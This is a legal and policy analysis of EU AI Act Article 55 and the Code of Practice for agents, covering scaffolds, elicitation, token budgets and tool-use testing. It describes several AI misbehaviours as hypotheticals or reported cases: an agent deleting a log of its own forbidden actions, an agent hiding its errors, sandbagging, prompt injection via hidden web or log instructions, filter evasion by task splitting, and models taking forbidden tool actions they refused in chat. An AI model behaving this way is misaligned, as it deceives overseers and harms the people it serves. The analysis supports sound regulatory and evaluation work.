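Suppose B's agent misreads a fault report and deletes C's customer database. This is a disaster for C, but a much weaker model could make the same mistake, and would probably make it more often. The risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so Article 55 does not require A to test for it.

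Larger damage would not be enough on its own to make the risk systemic. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. If C's agent caused a blackout, the harm would reach a whole city, and recital 110 mentions chain reactions of that size. But the definition requires that the risk can spread across the value chain. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* takes this to mean diffusion into the services and applications built on a model, whereas a blackout spreads through the grid. One could argue from the recital that a single event is enough, and a court might accept this for a very grave one, but the risk would still have to be specific to the capabilities of advanced models.

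The agent's reason for deleting the database can change the answer, because Article 55 is concerned with risks and a small incident can reveal a large one. If the agent deleted the database because it contained the log of the agent's own forbidden actions, the incident would be evidence of a loss-of-control risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

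An agent that helps intruders attack many networks is the clearest case. Advanced models let people with less expertise carry out attacks they previously could not, which raises the risk above that of weaker models, and everyone with access to A's API has the same capability. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that attackers, most likely a group sponsored by the Chinese state, had used agents based on its Claude model for cyber-espionage. Intruders can write the scaffold themselves, without an integrator like B. A defender of the narrow reading would agree that A must assess this risk but might allow A to do so by asking the model questions about vulnerabilities, which would be a poor way to find out what intruders could do with an agent.

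The hardest case is when many agents built on A's model fail in the same way. The failure spreads along the value chain almost by definition, because every product inherits it, and many small losses can add up to a significant one. Whether it counts as a systemic risk also depends on whether the flaw is specific to advanced capabilities. If the model mixes up European and American dates, thousands of agents may book the wrong deliveries, but weaker models have such flaws too, and a large total loss does not make the flaw specific to advanced capabilities.

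Hidden instructions are a harder case. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how instructions that attackers hid on a website caused Google's Antigravity agent to steal login credentials and code. A trick that works on one agent may well work on others that use the same model. Less advanced models also fall for such tricks, perhaps more readily, so the weakness is not specific to frontier models. But an attacker who takes over a very capable agent can do more with it. If risk combines probability and severity, the greater severity could outweigh the lower probability. A would have to measure both to know, which may be reason enough to run the tests.

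Whether Article 55 covers failures that arise from interactions between agents is even less settled. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the model tendencies that providers should evaluate. An agent could contribute to either even if none of its outputs is harmful on its own. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Code acknowledges such risks but gives no guidance on how to reduce them where the agents interact, or on whether model providers are responsible for them. The Commission could argue from the broad wording of Article 55(1)(b) that they are, at least when the agents run on the same model. If B's agent fails while interacting with an agent that runs on another company's model, A can see only one side of the exchange.

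Finally, suppose that B ships its agent with administrator rights on every customer's servers and no approval step, although the maintenance work could be done with fewer rights and an approval step. No other integrator does this. The risk comes from B's settings and disappears if B changes them. It is not a systemic risk merely because the agent contains a systemic-risk model, and Article 55 does not require A to find B's mistake. If A's documentation recommended those settings, or if half of A's customers used them, excessive permissions would be a foreseeable part of how people use the model, and A would have to consider what its model could do with them.

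### Regulating models and systems when the risk comes from deployment

Gardhouse and colleagues make a broader criticism based on problems like these. They call the Act "artifact-centric", meaning that it regulates discrete technical objects and assumes that someone can identify each object's risks, attribute them to a particular company and reduce them. But an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, which can change every week.

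An agent can become more dangerous while its classification by intended use and its model's classification by capability stay the same. C might let the agent read log files in January and restart servers across the whole network in February. A's model still has the same training compute, and B still sells the agent for software maintenance. Unless the change gives the agent a new, high-risk purpose, nobody's obligations under the Act increase.

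Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, sees a more basic problem: Article 55 still asks a provider to foresee and list harms before deployment, which is difficult for general agents. He argues that risk assessment for products needs a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and some idea of how likely and how severe the harms are. A general agent has no narrow purpose, can combine actions in ways nobody planned, and can change the probability of harm through its own conduct. Harm may also come from a sequence of steps that each look harmless, so filters on inputs and outputs miss it.

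He thinks the risk can be measured in some settings. For an agent in a closed environment, one can write down constraints, such as never deleting production data, and add up the possible violations, weighting each by its probability over the agent's course of action. The result depends on both the agent and its environment, so it would differ between a test server at B and the live network at C. The method needs a fairly closed setting because nobody can estimate the probabilities in an open one. For general agents, he proposes designing them to recognise and follow legal norms, much as people do.

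The best reply to this criticism is that Article 55 uses the model mainly to identify a responsible company, since somebody has to be answerable and a model's provider is easy to find, and then gives that company duties that go well beyond the model. Point (b) covers risks from use, and recital 114 describes continuous assessment and monitoring after release, so Faroldi is too quick to place the whole burden before deployment. He also overstates how much foresight the law demands. The provider has to foresee that an agent might break into other computers, which is no longer difficult, but not the sequence of commands it would use. Faroldi himself notes that Chapter V, unlike the rules for high-risk systems, requires no intended purpose, which makes it better suited to general agents than the rest of the Act.

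Addressing risks at the model level can also be more efficient. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that model providers can deal with some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, more reliably than thousands of integrators with overlapping safeguards. Their comparison with American law also supports the reply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act tie the stricter duties to characteristics of the developer rather than to a technical object. This avoids some classification problems, but the laws cover only large developers and could miss a small company with a very capable agent. They also would not require anyone to check C's permissions.

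Faroldi's alternative is agents that follow the law. He argues that general agents can respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", but an evaluator would still have to find out whether a developer had designed one properly. His more modest recommendation is to test agents for harmful sequences of actions as well as harmful outputs. This needs no new law for systemic-risk models, because the phrase "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a) already leaves room for it.

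The reply works well for cyberattacks and loss of control but badly for B's reckless settings. Article 55 does not apply to local risks, so a duty to assess them exists only if the rules for systems impose one. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that regulators look to contract, tort and financial law, which already govern many of the areas where agents operate, but they leave the details to future work.

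They also find that the Act hardly reaches the firms that make an agent's tools, which are often neither model providers nor system providers. When these firms supply tools for high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on written agreements between them and the system provider, for which the AI Office may draft voluntary model terms. Suppose B rents a remote-access tool from such a firm, and a fault in the tool lets B's agent into servers that C had closed to it. A may never have heard of the tool, and if the agent isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require B and the toolmaker to have any agreement about the tool.

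## How the Code of Practice puts tools and scaffolds into model evaluation

Article 55 doesn't specify which tools or software Company A must use when it tests its model. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice is more specific, even though AI systems are outside its scope.

Under recital (b) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories take account of a model's foreseeable surroundings, including the system architecture, other software and computing power, because these influence the model's effects. For instance, they can make safeguards more or less effective.

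Suppose A's filter blocks API requests that ask for help with breaking into a network. An attacker could write a scaffold that splits the break-in into forty small programming questions and sends them from several accounts. The filter would then catch much less, even though the model and the filter are unchanged. A would probably find this out only if it tested with a scaffold that splits tasks in the same way.

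### Signatories and other providers

The Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. However, under the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with Article 55.

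Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's page now lists 21 and, separately, xAI. The Commission notes that new signatures can take time to appear, but that doesn't explain why the list is shorter. The safety chapter probably matters to only a few of these companies, including OpenAI. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, the company described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code.

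A company that hasn't signed has to use other means to show how it complies. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines also require it to report its measures to the AI Office, and it may receive more requests for information than a signatory would. Signing may also reduce a fine. Orrick notes that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting non-signatories to report their measures unprompted, but the AI Office can get much of the same information by asking. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documents and information it needs to check compliance with Article 55. The first requests, in August 2026, covered external evaluations and monitoring after release, among other things.

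It is less clear whether a non-signatory has to test its model with realistic scaffolds. The Code's detailed rules on this don't apply to it, but the European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code adds nothing to the Act's obligations. On that view, Article 55 already requires realistic scaffolds, at least in substance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

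The Commission has confirmed that following the Code is enough, but not that every part of it is necessary. A non-signatory could test differently, for instance by running the strongest agents on the market against a test network instead of building its own scaffold. A test that gave the model no tools would be much harder to defend.

### From risk sources to the Model Report

A signatory carries out a full assessment before it releases a model and again when certain conditions change. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, reduces them and starts again. Nearly every step involves tools and scaffolds.

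Identification involves looking at where a risk might come from. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its configuration lets it do). Tools appear under two of these headings, because the ability to use tools is a capability and access to them is an affordance. A model that can operate a command line has the capability even if nobody has connected one, and B supplies the affordance when it builds the agent. Autonomy similarly has two entries, one for the model's ability to work on its own and one for how closely people supervise it.

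The appendix also mentions other AI systems more than once and lists interaction with them as a separate source of risk. Some entries concern things far removed from A's own business, such as the number of people who use a system containing the model and the vulnerability of the environment the model might affect. A has to consider all the listed sources but doesn't have to conclude that any of them is present in its case, and the list is not exhaustive.

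Under Measure 2.2, A then writes scenarios that describe how each risk might occur. The measure requires only that the scenarios be appropriate, including in number and level of detail. The scenarios determine which attackers A has to imitate in its tests. If A's only cyber scenario involves a teenager with a chat account, weak tests will be enough, but the AI Office could object that this is not appropriate. A would struggle to answer, because signatories have to take account of information about serious incidents, such as the cyber-espionage that Anthropic disclosed, when they identify risks.

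Measure 3.2 covers the evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. They must include open-ended testing, in which evaluators explore the model to find behaviour that nobody predicted. A must also design the tests using information from outside its own laboratory, such as market analyses, incident databases or interviews with experts. The results need external validity, meaning that they are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A can support this by documenting how its test environment differs from real conditions. The rules on tools and scaffolds are in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation.

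A provider reports the results to the AI Office in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, it has to describe how it elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model fully elicited. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. For a test of an agent, a useful sample would be the whole sequence of commands and results, so that a specialist could judge whether the scaffold was any good.

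Measure 7.3 also requires A to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. For example, A might write that it expects maintenance agents to ask a person for approval before they change a live server. If B then sells an agent without an approval step, the AI Office can compare A's written assumption with how the agent works. Measure 7.2 also requires A to state the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

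Measure 7.6 requires A to revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing power at run time, changed integrations into AI systems, and incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If A makes the change that triggers the update, such as adding code execution to its API, it must finish the new assessment and the revised report before releasing the change. If the change comes from elsewhere, A must finish them within a reasonable time after becoming aware of it. For its most capable models, A must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as the one for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

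### The two minimums in Appendix 3.2

Elicitation is the technical work that brings out the full range of what a model can do. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires it to be at least state of the art and to guard against under-elicitation, where a poor test makes the model look weaker than it is, and deception by the model, such as sandbagging, where it deliberately performs badly. The appendix's examples of suitable techniques include fine-tuning, better prompts, and changes to scaffolding, tools and computing time. It also sets two minimum requirements.

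The first is that A must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in its scenarios, meaning their skill at getting results out of a model, not at hacking. For example, a group that knows little about power grids may be very good at building scaffolds.

The appendix doesn't describe these actors further, but the Code's glossary profiles the outside attackers against whom providers must secure their models. They are comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A doesn't have to use this profile when it tests for cyber offence, but it would have trouble justifying an assumption that people who might misuse its model have much less skill and money than people who might steal it. Professionals with that budget would try many prompts and scaffolds and keep whatever worked. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20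 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so A's testers may need more staff and computing power to make up for having less time.

The second minimum requirement is that A must match the model's expected use context, for instance through equivalent scaffolding or tool access. In judging what to expect, A should take into account integrations that are planned or considered for the model. It should also take into account integrations currently used with similar models, if it knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. A model is similar if A can assume that it has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, whether or not it is a systemic-risk model.

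A doesn't have to test every product, though. If thirty companies sell coding agents with a command line, one good scaffold with a command line can represent all of them. But A needs good grounds for excluding a use. A clause in its terms of service that forbids use in critical infrastructure is a weak ground. The Code itself suggests that providers collect information about breaches of their use restrictions, so its drafters evidently didn't expect every customer to obey them. A technical block would be a stronger ground.

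The wording leaves two smaller questions open. The appendix does not specify who must have planned or considered the integrations in the first group, and only the second group is limited to integrations that A knows of. The first group presumably covers A's own plans and those that customers have shared with it, perhaps during early access. Otherwise, A would have to match plans that B has never mentioned to anyone. The appendix also doesn't expressly mention integrations already running on A's own model. These matter whenever A updates its assessment, and it would be strange if they counted for less than planned ones.

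The first minimum matters more than the second for attacks by people who mean harm. But if B's agent starts hiding its own mistakes from C's engineers, there is no misuse actor. That scenario belongs under loss of control, and the second minimum is the one that obliges A to test the model in something like a maintenance agent.

Both are minimum requirements. Even if A expected people to use its model only for chat, and had good reason to expect only unskilled attackers, it would still have to meet the general requirement of state-of-the-art elicitation. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. A therefore can't justify a simple scaffold just by showing that its competitors use the same one.

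### Company A tests for cyber offence

Suppose A is about to release its model through an API that includes code execution. A will not publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. It knows that several companies sell server maintenance agents built on rival models, but it has never heard of B, which will start work on its agent after the release.

A must assess cyber offence because it is one of the four risks that the Code specifies for every signatory. The Code describes it as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A writes two scenarios. In the first, criminals with ordinary API accounts run agents that search hundreds of company networks for weaknesses and exploit them. In the second, an intruder plants instructions in a log file that a legitimate maintenance agent will read, to make the agent attack the network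 it maintains.

The Code contains no checklist for such a test. The table is one way of applying its general rules to these two scenarios.

| Part of the test | What A should use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version with the fewest safeguards, then the version for sale | The first shows what the model can do, the second whether the safeguards hold |
| Scaffold | A loop with planning, memory and retries, as good as skilled attackers could build | First minimum |
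| Command line and code execution | Both, on isolated machines | Similar models already have them in maintenance agents |
| Attack software | Common scanners and tools for exploiting vulnerabilities | Attackers have them |
| Other AI models | Several copies of the model working in parallel | Attackers can run several agents at once, and the Code counts other AI among a model's tools |
| Computing budget | Long runs and repeated attempts, up to what the criminals could afford | First minimum |
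| Fine-tuning | Enough to counter refusals and sandbagging, and more if outsiders could fine-tune the model | General rule on elicitation |
| Target | A realistic company network, including a maintenance agent that reads files the testers can alter | The two scenarios, and external validity |

A can leave B's scaffold, prompts and specialised tools out of its evaluation because it knows nothing about them. It doesn't need C's servers or passwords either. But it has to consider maintenance agents with a command line, because it knows that companies sell such agents built on similar models and can't rule out that someone will build one on A's model. So even without knowing about B, A will test with a scaffold that shares the main features of B's, though its quality may differ.

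It is less clear whether A must imitate an electricity network. If A doesn't know of any similar model at work in one, the second minimum doesn't require it. The first scenario might, because attackers choose their own targets and the Code's description of cyber offence mentions critical infrastructure. A would be wise to build a mock control system for that scenario, and could then use it for the maintenance agent with little extra effort.

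The test will probably still not cover the access that C grants. A's testers might give the maintenance agent a limited account and an approval step, as a careful company would, while C gives it administrator rights and lets it run unattended overnight.

Suppose the version without safeguards finds weaknesses in the test network but fails to complete a break-in in twenty attempts. A concludes that the risk is acceptable and explains why in the Model Report. A also records its assumption that maintenance agents in critical infrastructure work under supervision, and notes that its reasoning would no longer hold if the model completed a break-in with some scaffold. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless A has already assessed a similarly safe model or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

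### What developers reported in 2025

Outsiders may not learn which scaffold A used. Signatories give the AI Office the full Model Report but have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. B would benefit from the details but has no right to them under the Code.

Some developers publish more than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers reported about 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Four of the eight have signed the safety chapter.

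The institute's comparison lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations, which let a model work longer on a hard task. It also lists "pass@5" results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These results count a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Both practices allow for a patient attacker, though five attempts are few compared with what an attacker could make against hundreds of networks. Neither shows whether the test resembled the agents that customers run, because a model can have plenty of tokens and five attempts in a scaffold that no professional would use.

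### Unknown integrations and later scaffolds

The second minimum depends on what A knows, and the Code doesn't define what counts as knowing. Every request from B's agent passes through A's servers, including the commands the model proposes and their results. A therefore has a good deal of information about B's product, even if nobody at A has looked at it. If only actual knowledge counts, A has an incentive not to look, because what it finds may oblige it to run more tests.

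The Code limits this incentive by requiring monitoring after release. Under Measure 3.5, A has to gather information about the model's affordances and effects. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, watching software repositories and public forums, and logging that preserves privacy. The AI Office has encouraged providers to study actual use, an approach it presented to signatories at a meeting of their joint taskforce on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* presents this as a shift to mandatory continuous observation. This slightly overstates the change, because by the magazine's own account the AI Office said that analysing use *can* be part of the monitoring.

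There is also a legal argument for a wider notion of knowledge. Under recital (i), signatories interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses similar methods to interpret Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers wording, context and purpose, along with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should have practical effect. Applied to Appendix 3.2, these methods suggest that A should be treated as knowing what it would have learned from the monitoring it promised to carry out. Because of proportionality, A would have to do far less than read all of its customers' traffic.

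A's lawyers would reply that the drafters wrote "known" here and "reasonably foreseeable" in recital (b), so they must have meant different things. That is a fair point, and no court has ruled on it. The AI Office may care more about whether A took its monitoring seriously than about the exact meaning of "known".

It may also get better ways to check. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider for an extended period. One question for the workshop is whether that access should include internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. An evaluator with such access might be able to tell whether A had really never encountered agents like B's.

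A different problem is that the glossary doesn't define "materially", although the duty to update the Model Report depends on it. The main test in Measure 7.6 is whether something has materially undermined A's justification, so the importance of a change depends on what A wrote. A's case rested partly on the model failing all twenty break-in attempts. If a new scaffold lets it succeed once, that case is seriously weakened. If A had instead reported ten successes and relied on strict vetting of its customers, a rise to twelve would matter much less. A provider can therefore make updates less likely by writing a vague justification, unless the AI Office objects when it reads the report.

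Gradual change is another difficulty because the Code has no explicit rule for adding small changes together. If C widens the agent's access a little every month, no single change looks material. The six-monthly report may not cover these changes either, since A could claim that its model's affordances had not changed. That claim would be doubtful because Appendix 1.3 treats access to tools as an affordance without specifying who grants it.

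Someone may also invent a much better scaffold after the release. A couldn't have tested with it, but A can't ignore it under the Code, because developments that materially improve evaluation methods, or undermine the validity of earlier tests, are grounds for an update under Measure 7.6. Between full assessments, A also has to run lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, which it can define by time, computing power or changes in affordances. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, A can restrict access to its API, whereas a provider that had published its weights could do much less.

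Before release, A's main protection against later scaffolds is the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires. When A decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to allow for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and a sensible size depends on how much a better scaffold can add to the capabilities of an unchanged model.

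## How much scaffolds and tools change what a model can do

A better scaffold can improve an unchanged model's performance a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task and on what the old scaffold lacked. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed how much additions such as tools and scaffolds can improve a model without retraining. Several groups have since measured how the same models perform in different set-ups. Their results help in judging how large a safety margin Company A needs and whether its tests can cover an agent like B's.

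### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with them. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

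The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to play and lets it carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from a shorter version.

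The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. The table compares the harnesses at each setting, with the cost of each run rounded to thousands of US dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
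| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points more in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, as TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting.

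OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that probably explains the gap. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed a sixth as many output tokens (the small chunks of text that models write in). OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra point in the same direction.

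These are puzzle games with fixed rules, so the numbers don't carry over to attacks on networks. The gap also exists partly because OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which the Standard harness withholds. But the missing features were settings in the developer's API that any integrator could have switched on. If A sells such features, it could hardly claim that a test without them is state of the art.

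Differences in scaffolds also make it easy to get comparisons between models wrong. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9% score. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Code exempts similarly safe models from external evaluation based on such comparisons, which mean little if the two models ran in different scaffolds.

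ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it execute code in a sandbox. Astra wrote its own map readers, search algorithms and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it had tested for comparison had no such tools.

### Commercial agents against general scaffolds

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of these estimates use two general scaffolds. ReAct lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe is more elaborate, with one copy of the model giving advice before each step while others propose and rate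 possible actions.

Some readers doubted METR's results because they expected commercial coding agents to do much better. METR therefore compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping), Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate for Opus 4.5.

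The test covered two models from 2025, and its non-significant result doesn't rule out moderate differences. Claude Code and Codex are also mostly for people who check in on the agent's work, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone watching. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. METR thinks small changes could moderately improve both products. Still, the test would probably have detected a gap as large as the one on ARC-AGI-3. One plausible explanation for the result is that METR's scaffolds already gave the models what they needed, so more elaborate instructions and planning added little.

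*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer advantage for specialised scaffolds. The study covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, from web navigation to customer service. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, a scaffold built for the benchmark beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, where agents fix faults in real software, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. Fixing software faults is close to B's business, so B's agent could well do better at server maintenance than A's model does in a general scaffold.

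The best scaffold also depended on the model. On web tasks, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models in one called SeeAct. METR also has preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A provider therefore can't safely copy the scaffold that worked best for a competitor's model.

Kapoor and colleagues also report that one web agent cost nine times as much as another for almost the same accuracy, but those agents used different models as well as different scaffolds. When they reviewed the logs, they found that a scaffold for an airline customer service benchmark contained real examples from the test, so they excluded its results. A scaffold can therefore make a model look better than it is, which is a good reason for the AI Office to look at logs as well as scores.

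### Ranking models and ranking systems

Scores from an agent test could reflect mainly the model or mainly the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's data to separate the two. By then the data covered 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences between the models or systems it compares. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is:

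reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T comes from some models being better at particular tasks, S from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and E from everything else. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but leaves S/s unchanged. If S were as large as M, for example, a test with one scaffold could never get above 0.5, however many tasks it had. With four scaffolds, the limit would be 0.8.

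Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by no more than about 0.10, and on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

The lowest figures are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similar the model rankings would be under two scaffolds. Their estimate for Online Mind2Web is 0.151, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

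A also mainly needs to know whether its model can do something dangerous, not how it ranks against others. That makes the problem worse, because Hardy and colleagues found that, on every benchmark, absolute scores were considerably less reliable than rankings. A test in a single scaffold mainly measures that combination of model and scaffold. If A has money left after a well-designed test, a second good scaffold may be a better use of it than another hundred similar tasks.

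### Token budgets

An evaluator also decides how long the model may work on a task, usually by setting a token limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this limit most closely in cybersecurity. Its *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate for the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

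Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI says it can't tell precisely how much of the improvement comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

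High token limits are affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The outside attackers in the Code's glossary, who can spend up to €1 million on one operation, could pay for around 100,000 such runs. A's twenty failed break-ins would therefore be weak evidence that these attackers would fail.

The effect varies between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold, with budgets well above those evaluators usually publish. The table gives the average gain beyond the usual budget, or beyond the upper end of the range where published budgets vary.

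| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

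The gains on mathematics and expert knowledge had a spread almost as large as their averages, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. Budgets still matter for software tasks. The gains there were small, but the usual limits are already high, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores stopped rising early for every model. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

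Letting the models submit several answers also raised results, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was correct. Few real users could do that, although someone trying to break into a server would soon find out whether an attempt had worked.

Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. On AISI's cyber tasks, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A safety margin that was large enough for A's previous model may therefore be too small for the next one.

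Researchers disagree about whether the gains eventually stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system, and found no plateau. In later data from McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently wasn't good enough to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

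*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the best argument for keeping the duty on the model. The paper found that, in every period studied, performance levels off as the inference budget grows, and models trained with more compute do better at any budget. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much compute at inference to perform as well. A large inference budget can compensate for a weaker model up to a point, but the best results also need a strong model.

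### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

The tests so far measure what a model can do, but providers also rely on models to refuse harmful requests, and they often test this in an ordinary chat. An agent can cause harm through a tool call without writing anything objectionable, so a refusal in chat is useful evidence about an agent only if the model also refuses when it is acting as an agent.

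In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, first in chat and then with tools, such as one for placing trades or one for retrieving patient records. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as skipping a required authorisation. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools, each model took a forbidden action on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

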